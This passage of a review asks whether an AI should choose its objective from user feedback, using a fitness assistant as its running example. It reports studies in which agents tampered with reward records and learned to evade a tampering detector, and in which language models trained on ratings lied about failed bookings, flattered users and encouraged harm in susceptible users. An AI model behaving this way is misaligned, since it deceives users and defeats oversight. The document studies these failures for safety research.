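The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written and put in an envelope an hour from now if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but this gives it no information about what that person would have written.

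The method fits poorly with feedback on results. If nobody had switched the assistant on, its user would never have tried the moderate plan, so she would have had no opinion of it. The designers could instead compare against a cautious default plan, but the assistant would then have to guess how she would have rated weeks she never lived through.

Armstrong proposed in 2015 to compensate the agent for each change of objective instead. Suppose the agent is maximising $u$ and receives a signal to switch to $v$. A random device has a tiny chance of blocking the signal for good. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

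$$U = v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid u \to v] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid u \to u] + C,$$

where $u \to v$ means that the switch happens, $u \to u$ means that the device blocks it, and $C$ collects the constants from earlier switches. If the fitness assistant expects to earn 10 on steps without the switch and 7 on sleep with it, its utility after the switch is its sleep score minus 7 plus 10. It expects a total of 10 either way. If it expected only 2 on sleep, the formula would subtract 2 and the total would still be 10. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues $u$ fully until the switch and $v$ fully afterwards, and gains nothing by encouraging or blocking it.

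He also acknowledges that an indifferent agent has no incentive to learn better values or protect the equipment that updates them. If deleting the rating form freed enough phone memory to record one more walk, the assistant would delete it. It could also create helper programs that lack the updating rule. And it would sacrifice anything it is about to value for a tiny gain in what it values now. On the evening before a switch from steps to sleep, it would recommend a midnight walk, because the formula cancels any harm to her sleep. Designers could add a preference for learning, but that would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent.

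### Altering the record

Tampering with the recorded signal is the crudest way to steer feedback, and it has the most developed technical remedy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from an agent that takes an action and then receives a rating of it. If the action corrupts the rating, the system never gets an accurate rating of that action. The paper's remedy, decoupled approval, is to draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, a person rates the other, and training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely.

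Suppose the assistant can suggest a walk, which the user would rate 4, or edit the rating log, which she would rate 1. Editing adds 5 to the next rating the system records. Under ordinary training, suggesting a walk earns 4 and editing earns 6, so the assistant learns to edit. Now suppose it uses decoupled approval and starts with both actions equally likely. Half of all ratings get the extra 5, whichever action the user is rating. Suggesting a walk averages 6.5 and editing averages 3.5. The difference is still 3, as in her honest ratings, so the assistant learns to suggest walks.

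In general, let $k$ be the rated action, $\delta(k)$ its honest rating and $c$ the corruption. The average push that training gives the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because probabilities always add up to one, so the corruption drops out on average.

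Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The table shows how often agents tampered and how much real reward they earned. Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard training algorithms.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average real reward |
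|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a reward it could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rating each action by itself, which removed the incentive to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling removed another 12 to 14 percentage points. The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

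In these experiments, a neural network trained on the true reward supplied the approval instead of people, and the results average only two training runs. Uesato and colleagues assume that the person rates accurately and considers long-term consequences. A person can rate honestly and still overlook a harm to the user's welfare, and decoupling does not correct that error.

The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the rating is about. Some such limit is necessary, because Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that learning is impossible if corruption can take any form, which could include overwriting every rating with the same number. But Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real situations. Suppose that editing the log adds 8, but only to ratings of editing. The average recorded rating of editing is then $1 + 8p$,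 where $p$ is now the probability that the assistant is editing at the time, and this exceeds the walk's rating of 4 once $p$ passes 3/8. If editing is initially rarer than that, training makes it rarer still. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval may work for a similar reason even where their assumption fails, but they haven't proved it.

Decoupled approval protects against tampering, but it also conflicts with the main attraction of Silver and Sutton's proposal, which is that users rate real results. The user would follow one plan and rate another that she hadn't tried, so she would have to predict how it would turn out, which is the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid. Uesato and colleagues accept that such feedback may be harder to give.

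### Choosing what to ask and show

An agent can still influence the answers that go into a secure record. Armstrong lists ways it could do this just by asking questions. It could choose whom to ask, question them when they are tired, or use a word that they understand differently than it does. It could also choose its examples. In the trolley problem, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train into one person than to pushing one person in front of it, although the two cases have much the same structure. An agent that learns general principles from people's answers could pick the case that leads to the principle it wants.

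A rule that the assistant must ask neutral questions would be hard to write, because people often form a preference while answering. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence for this. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and their preferences also change depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. The probability of selecting objective A therefore depends on how the assistant words its question. If three ordinary wordings gave probabilities of 45%, 50% and 60%, they would be worth 5.6, 6 and 6.8, and training could favour the third even if nobody had written a leading question.

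Some of this influence comes from the company, not the policy. Kanwal and Tran's model separates the agent's action from the interaction structure, which is how the product presents information and collects answers. Designers and institutions set that structure. A company could set the wording and timing of its rating form and prevent the policy from changing them, but the assistant would still decide what happened in the hour before the form appeared.

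### Changing the person

The agent can also act on the person who gives the feedback. The pressure Byrnes warned about could work because a frightened user can give five stars just as a contented one can. If the system used the user's facial expression as feedback instead, a forced or drug-induced smile could give the same signal as real happiness, and so satisfy an objective based on that signal.

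Persuasion is harder to classify, because the user's feedback afterwards may be sincere. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up content with a poor diet, an outcome that might have horrified her earlier self.

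Carroll and colleagues model this by giving the person a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a reward function $R_\theta$ for each state. The agent's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world. They say that a policy influences the person if it leads to a different pattern of states over time than doing nothing would. In their main example, Bob initially rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. If the agent maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total from exposure is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so exposure is worthwhile from the third step on.

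They prove a general result for a simple case with two possible reward functions and a predictable, irreversible change from one to the other. If the agent can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, influence becomes the best policy once the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose the agent loses 12 rating points in total while arguing with the fitness user that she never cared about sleep, and each weekly rating after she is convinced is half a point higher. The gains make up for the loss after 24 weeks. Planning over shorter periods removes this incentive but leaves others, such as the incentive to use clickbait, which gets attention immediately but loses trust later.

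The designers could try to say whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a weakness in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Holds her to preferences she might outgrow |
| The person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
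| The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | May allow little except doing nothing |
| The person now, with no regard for the future | Can still reward influence, and limits ability |
| One version that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version she could become, none worse off than without the AI | May allow only doing nothing |

Selecting an objective by feedback on its results is closest to the second row. A user who has lived with a plan for a month knows more about it than she did before, which was Silver and Sutton's argument for judging results. But her preferences may also have changed by then, and this method ignores her earlier ones. In Bob's case, an agent that counted only his final opinion would expose him to conspiracy theories even if it planned just one step ahead.

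Kanwal and Tran object to the test in the last row of the table because doing nothing always passes it, so a system that followed it would probably often do nothing. They argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed altered the emotions people expressed. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. These studies show that a product can change its users, but neither involved an agent that learned to do so for reward.

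Kanwal and Tran want the system to improve its estimate of a person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the conflict it may create between her immediate wants and her longer-term commitments. Another caps her dissatisfaction, at the end, with the whole course of events. Alice's case would pass the second limit because she ends up content. Kanwal and Tran also want influence "bounded against manipulation", which could exclude her case, but a system would need some way to tell manipulation from help, since therapists and teachers also set out to change how people judge things. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the mathematics alone can make this distinction, because the same numbers also fit a version of Bob's story in which the influence seems desirable.

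### Language models that targeted susceptible users

The most direct experiments on this question date from 2024 and used small language models and simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained Meta model. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the users' approval or disapproval, and training made well-rated replies more likely. The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings and lasted one or two turns.

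In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users reacted badly to news of the failure, so the model learned to claim to have made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and also in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

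Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues reduced the susceptible share of users in the therapy conversations to 2%. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The same pattern appeared in a further test where the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

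A system that selected objectives by average ratings would probably keep such behaviour. If the behaviour raised the ratings of the susceptible 2% from 4 to 9 and left everyone else's unchanged, the overall average would rise by only 0.1. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points, that gain would be twice its standard error in a test with about 3,200 users in each group, which is small for a large company. Yet an inspector who read a hundred randomly chosen conversations would find only two harmful ones on average, and about 13% of the time would find none.

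Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. General tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model.

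When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This written reasoning could also mislead an inspector, although it may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. The researchers chose what the susceptible users would reward, so the experiments show what happens when a model is trained on such feedback, but not how common that feedback is. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions, where less was at stake. They also expect user feedback to be easier to exploit than paid raters' judgements, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater but can learn a lot about its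 user. A fitness assistant that selects its objective from one user's feedback would have months of that user's conversations, heart rate data and sleep data.

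## How well does approval track human welfare?

A user's ratings can be a poor guide to how well her life is going, even when they are sincere and the system reads them correctly. This problem can remain even if nobody tampers with the record and the assistant neither asks leading questions nor tries to change her.

### Four things that can come apart

Approval in the moment is the rating a person gives right after reading a suggestion or finishing a conversation. Approval after the consequences are known is the rating she would give after seeing how things turned out. A settled preference is something she wants on reflection and still wants from week to week. These three can conflict with one another and with her welfare, even for a single person using an AI system for fitness.

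| Pair | A case where they disagree |
|---|---|
| Approval in the moment and approval afterwards | She gives five stars to a message saying that a quarrel with her running partner was his fault. A month later he no longer runs with her, and she wishes she had apologised. |
| Approval in the moment and settled preference | She has resolved to be asleep by eleven, and she gives a thumbs-up to a podcast suggested at midnight. |
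| Approval in the moment and welfare | She gives one star to dull, painful knee exercises that will keep her running for twenty years. |
| Approval afterwards and settled preference | She is delighted with a race time that she owes to caffeine pills, and would still rather run without them. |
| Approval afterwards and welfare | She is pleased with the weight she has lost, and doesn't know that her bones have thinned. |
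| Settled preference and welfare | She has always wanted the river on her old route cleaned up. The council does it after she has moved abroad, and she never hears about it. |

Write $A_0$ for approval in the moment, $A_1$ for approval afterwards, $P$ for the score her settled preferences would give and $W$ for welfare, all on one scale. Then

$$|A_0 - W| \;\le\; |A_0 - A_1| + |A_1 - P| + |P - W|.$$

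If a system waits for results before it asks for a rating, the first term on the right disappears and the other two remain. The size of the last term depends partly on what welfare is.

### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three kinds. On a pleasure account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On a desire account, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On an objective account, some things, such as friendship, health and knowledge, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

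The three accounts agree in many cases. An inflamed tendon hurts, frustrates the user's plans and damages her health, so it is a loss on all three accounts. They differ when someone is contented but mistaken. Suppose the user never regrets the quarrel because she still believes it was her partner's fault. On a pleasure account, she has lost little. On a desire account, her loss depends on whether she wanted to keep the friend or to know the truth about him. On an objective account, she is worse off even if she is cheerful, because she has lost a friendship and acquired a false belief.

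The accounts also differ over how far feedback could be trusted. Many who hold a desire account count only desires about the person's own life that she would keep if she knew the facts. This excludes the desire about the river and leaves little difference between $P$ and $W$, so a system that learned her informed, settled preferences would know almost everything it needed. On an objective account, she could be wrong about what is good for her even if her approval were informed and lasting.

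In *Position*, a conference paper on language models and well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) decline to choose between the accounts. They point out that an athlete can be in severe discomfort but proud of a personal record, and that someone can enjoy smoking but despise the habit. They argue that satisfaction in the moment is an incomplete measure of well-being whichever account is right.

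### Flattering advice

Language models tend to agree with and flatter the people they talk to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

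The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute adapted from the forum and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that did one or the other. Afterwards, all participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the average rating after endorsement minus the average after criticism.

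| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the quality of flattering replies 9 to 15% higher, trusted the source more and were more willing to consult it again. A system that chose its objective by such ratings would favour flattery.

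Participants who believed an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who believed a person had, but the reply shifted their judgement just as much.

Cheng and colleagues measured judgements and intentions immediately after one exchange, but not whether anyone later apologised or was better off for it. The forum's verdict is some evidence that participants in the imagined conflicts moved in the wrong direction. But in the live chats, only the participant described the conflict, and some of those who grew surer of themselves may have been right. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of endorsement and criticism.

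Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral version of a model, using a second pass to remove affirming language from its replies. In a side experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Criticism may therefore explain part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

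### Three weeks of flattery

The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, chosen to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. About a quarter of them did not talk to an AI. The rest had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. They discussed questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

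| Measure | Flattering version compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Mood after each conversation | Better |
| Helpfulness of the conversation | Rated higher |
| Emotional well-being over the trial | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions (1 to 7) | 5.51 against 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference |

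These outcomes come closer to welfare than anything in the experiments on conflicts, but what they show depends on the account of welfare. On a pleasure account, welfare is roughly emotional well-being, which did not change. On a desire account, the participants got conversations they liked, but most people also want to enjoy their friends' company. On an objective account, friendship itself counts, but the participants saw other people as much as before and felt about as well understood by them, so it isn't clear that they lost any friendship. The drop of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. Three weeks is too short to show whether the drop would grow.

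Participants continued to rate the flattering conversations as more helpful throughout the trial, even as their social satisfaction fell. A system that selected its objective using only ratings of the assistant would therefore have counted the flattery as a success. Ibrahim and colleagues think participants were comparing the AI with people. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. The gap was only 0.13 points in the flattering group, and this difference statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in social satisfaction.

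### Winning approval through the relationship

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions, unlabeled, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the flattering version. They were more likely than others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

*Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines "social reward hacking" as using social and emotional cues to shape what a user wants or perceives, in order to earn short-term rewards at the expense of her long-term psychological well-being. These rewards include high ratings, longer conversations and more personal disclosure. Social reward hacking differs from tampering because the user's ratings are sincere and accurately recorded. It also covers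 more than flattery, since an assistant could tell a user frankly that her training plan is poor and still raise its rating by seeming to have missed her over the weekend.

Suppose a user's rating adds a score for the usefulness of the advice to a score for the warmth of the relationship. One reward function leads to behaviour that earns 6 for usefulness and 1 for warmth, and another leads to behaviour that earns 4 for each. The upper level picks the second because its total is 8 rather than 7, even though it leads to worse advice. The designers could ask about usefulness separately, but people may not be able to judge it separately from warmth. In the three-week trial, the participants who felt best understood also called the conversations more helpful.

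However, warmth can also benefit users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google, cites evidence that AI companions can relieve loneliness and that practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make someone more confident in the real one. A high score for warmth can accompany either a gain or a loss in welfare, and only evidence from the rest of the user's life can show which. The effect may also be stronger in products than in the trial, because the trial's chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas a fitness assistant would remember months of them.

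### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in real use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to such disempowerment. A language model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its severity ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

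Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also applied their classification of disempowerment potential to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

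The pattern changed where the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations in which people had acted against their own values received far fewer thumbs-up than average. In the main sample, for example, some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But conversations in which people had taken on false beliefs still scored above average. Some of those people had ended relationships because they believed in conspiracies against them, and most of them showed no regret. Seeing the consequences corrected people's approval when they recognised a mistake, but not when their beliefs about the consequences were wrong. People in the second group would probably have expressed gratitude in a later survey.

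The study did not measure welfare, and mostly did not measure actual disempowerment. Its definition of disempowerment is closest to an objective account of welfare that values truth and autonomy, or to a desire account that counts only informed desires. Someone who lets Claude write all her messages and is happy with the results might be doing well on a pleasure account. The comparison with ratings is observational. People chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, so a tendency to rate personal conversations generously is unlikely to explain it.

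Companies train on more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The reward model therefore lacked the strong bias toward disempowering replies that raw user ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

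### Engagement and stated preferences

Many systems infer approval from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent, instead of asking for it. Engagement often doesn't match what people say they prefer. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asking users about posts it had picked for them and posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. They did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had chosen.

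The audit compared engagement with users' stated preferences and with their feelings about particular posts. It didn't measure users' welfare, and a person may be better off for reading some posts she would rather not see. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking may have shown people more views from their own side.

A longer time horizon does not by itself bring engagement closer to welfare. Denton and colleagues recount how platforms moved from maximising clicks to maximising long-term value, which they mostly measured by whether people stayed. Users who cannot stop scrolling also stay, so retention can be high even when welfare is not. YouTube's self-modifying system can reward retention, so it could have the same problem.

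### People who give no feedback

A rating that perfectly tracked the user's welfare would still leave out everyone else's. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, who could not give a rating. Of these messages, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, likewise argues that the objective in social media counts a user's clicks but not the welfare of non-users affected by misinformation and polarisation, though he presents no new data. Denton and colleagues also describe losses that no single conversation causes. They cite experiments in which people who used AI produced more similar ideas, and a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise slowly eroded. Their future patients, unlike the specialists, could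 not rate the tool.

### Differences between users

Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery had no stronger effect on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Cheng and colleagues also found an effect across a broad range of participants, though people with favourable attitudes to AI became somewhat surer of themselves in one experiment. In the Claude conversations, however, both the potential for disempowerment and the signs that it had happened increased with the user's vulnerability, dependence and emotional attachment. About one in 300 of these conversations showed severe vulnerability.

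These findings are compatible. The trial had about 340 people in each group, so a harm that affects one person in a thousand would probably not have appeared in a given group. It is also possible that many people experience mild effects and only a few experience severe ones.

The same behaviour can also help one person and harm another. Denton and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions improved the well-being of people who already had a moderate social network, and others in which adolescents who confided only in chatbots felt less meaning and connection. A five-star rating may therefore predict a different effect on welfare when it comes from a user with close friends than from a user with none, but a system that pools ratings treats the two as equal.

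### Proposals to optimise for well-being

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the model disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

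Anderson and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages show romantic interest. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be reasonable. If the model repeats it for weeks, it can delay the person from looking at the situation honestly, but rating each reply separately doesn't penalise this. They suggest three alternatives, from least to most expensive. Developers could score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. Or they could compare whole conversations by the regret or clarity people report at the end.

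Denton and colleagues see the same fault in developers' assumption that what users prefer now is a reliable guide to what will benefit them and society later. They call this alignment myopia. In their review, they group the possible losses into four areas: thinking, relationships, emotional life, and identity and agency. They ask developers to balance immediate and long-term aims, and to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values.

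Both papers rely on evidence from other studies, and neither tests a model trained in the way it recommends. Anderson and colleagues cite one discouraging result, from a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve.

Choosing a measure would also reopen the philosophical dispute. Anderson and colleagues name two established questionnaires. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people judge their lives as a whole, which is a broad, reflective form of approval. The PERMA Profiler separately measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, which is close to a list of objective goods. A coach that improved its user's friendships but made her evenings less pleasant could score well on one questionnaire and badly on the other.

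Another weakness of an opt-in mode is that the people it could help most may not choose it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their 54.6% figure that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. But their participants chose between unlabelled chatbots after a few turns. Some people who enjoy flattery when they meet it might still choose a coach if the menu described one.

### The case for relying on approval

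Anyone who overrides a person's approval for her own good claims to know better than she does what is good for her. The fitness user knows whether she is grieving, whether her job is at risk and whether she would rather enjoy her forties than reach ninety. Her watch records none of this, so a company that trained its assistant to raise a well-being score could push her towards a life she doesn't want while reporting that she was thriving. Sharma and colleagues, who provide the most direct evidence against thumbs-up ratings, share this worry. They hold that each person has to discover her own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for hers risks disempowering her, even if its intentions are good.

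Commercial interest makes the worry more serious, because whoever defines welfare can define it as something profitable, as platforms did when they treated retention as long-term value. A star rating is crude, but the user controls it and can give one star to a product that scores as beneficial on its maker's index. Measuring well-being over months would also require follow-up questions or monitoring, which Anderson and colleagues acknowledge could be noisy, biased and intrusive.

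Users judge many tasks well. They can usually tell whether a summary covers what they needed or a recipe worked, and Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarising, coding and retrieving information. Software development alone made up about 40% of the Claude conversations, and those conversations had little potential for disempowerment. Users can still misjudge code, since training on human feedback has led models to mislead people about it. But the measured harms from flattery were small on average, and a company that stopped using approval for every task would lose a signal that is often reliable.

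Respect for autonomy is a strong reason to follow what a person wants when she has reflected and knows the facts, but a much weaker reason to follow a thumbs-up she gives at midnight or one based on a false belief the assistant encouraged. If she had resolved to be asleep by eleven, a system that counts only the midnight thumbs-up still overrides one of her wishes.

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that users consent, since they choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and can leave. They concede that this doesn't remove the problem, because defaults, labels and menus still steer people, and they want auditors to examine those too.

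### Standards that come with a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the view that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be weighed against each other on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards.

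A good personal trainer tells the truth about risks, refuses to train an injured knee and leaves the decision to race with the client. She doesn't try to maximise her client's ratings or take charge of the client's whole life. An assistant held to similar standards would have a reason to mention a user's injured knee even if the user disliked hearing about it, but no authority to choose the user's friends. Because people other than the user help to set the standards, they could also protect someone who never rates the assistant, such as the user's running partner.

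Anderson and colleagues' concierge, collaborator and coach are also roles, and the user picks among them. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, however, the user would not be the only one to decide what a role requires. Their view only partly suits a two-level system. Feedback could still select among reward functions that meet the role's standards, but the standards would have to be fixed independently of feedback. Otherwise, feedback would select a reward function that breaches them if the breach were popular.

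The approach is most convincing for roles that already exist. Medicine has long-standing principles about patients' interests and their right to make their own decisions, and doctors spend years learning to apply them. No comparable principles or training exist for an AI companion that talks to millions of people at once, remembers what each of them says, and belongs to a company that profits when they come back.

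## Why might a wrong objective be noticed late?

Silver and Sutton expect signs of human concern to change a paperclip machine's objective before the machine gets far. Whether this works depends on how quickly people notice the harm and stop it. The trials of flattering chatbots give some reason for doubt, since participants still rated flattery as more helpful after three weeks. But a late correction can be good enough if little harm builds up in the meantime.

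### What a delay costs

Suppose a wrong objective does 1 unit of harm a day at first, and the rate doubles every 10 days, perhaps because the product is gaining users. If people stop it on day $T$, the total harm is

$$H(T) = \int_0^T 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/10}-1\right).$$

The total harm is about 101 units by day 30 and 909 by day 60, so doubling the delay multiplies the harm by nine. One more day of delay adds about 8 units at day 30 and 64 at day 60.

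$T$ includes both the detection delay and the time people take to find the cause and fix it. If detection and repair each take 30 days, cutting the repair to 15 days reduces the total from 909 to 312.

The optimist's case is better when harm grows slowly or when people can undo it.

| How the harm behaves | Stopped on day 30 | Stopped on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 days | 101 | 909 |
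| Doubles every 30 days | 43 | 130 |
| Stays at 1 unit a day | 30 | 60 |
| Doubles every 10 days, but people can undo 90% of it | 10 | 91 |

Frequent checks help too. Suppose the harm doubles every ten days, each check has an even chance of catching the fault, and a catch stops the harm at once. Checking every five days then limits the average harm to about 20 units, and checking weekly limits it to 48. With a check every ten days, the average has no limit, because each interval doubles the harm while each check only halves the chance that the fault is still undetected. Real harm stops growing at some point, but the few cases where many checks in a row miss the fault would still account for most of the total.

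These figures hold only if the checks are independent. If every check relies on the same star ratings, the tenth check is no more likely than the first to catch a fault that the ratings don't reveal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update its staff added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Staff choose the signals and their weights, so the system did not select its own objective, but an upper level guided by user feedback might make the same kind of change.

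The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

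Before the launch, the company's offline tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model behaved slightly oddly, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged flattery. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process didn't test for it. It went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

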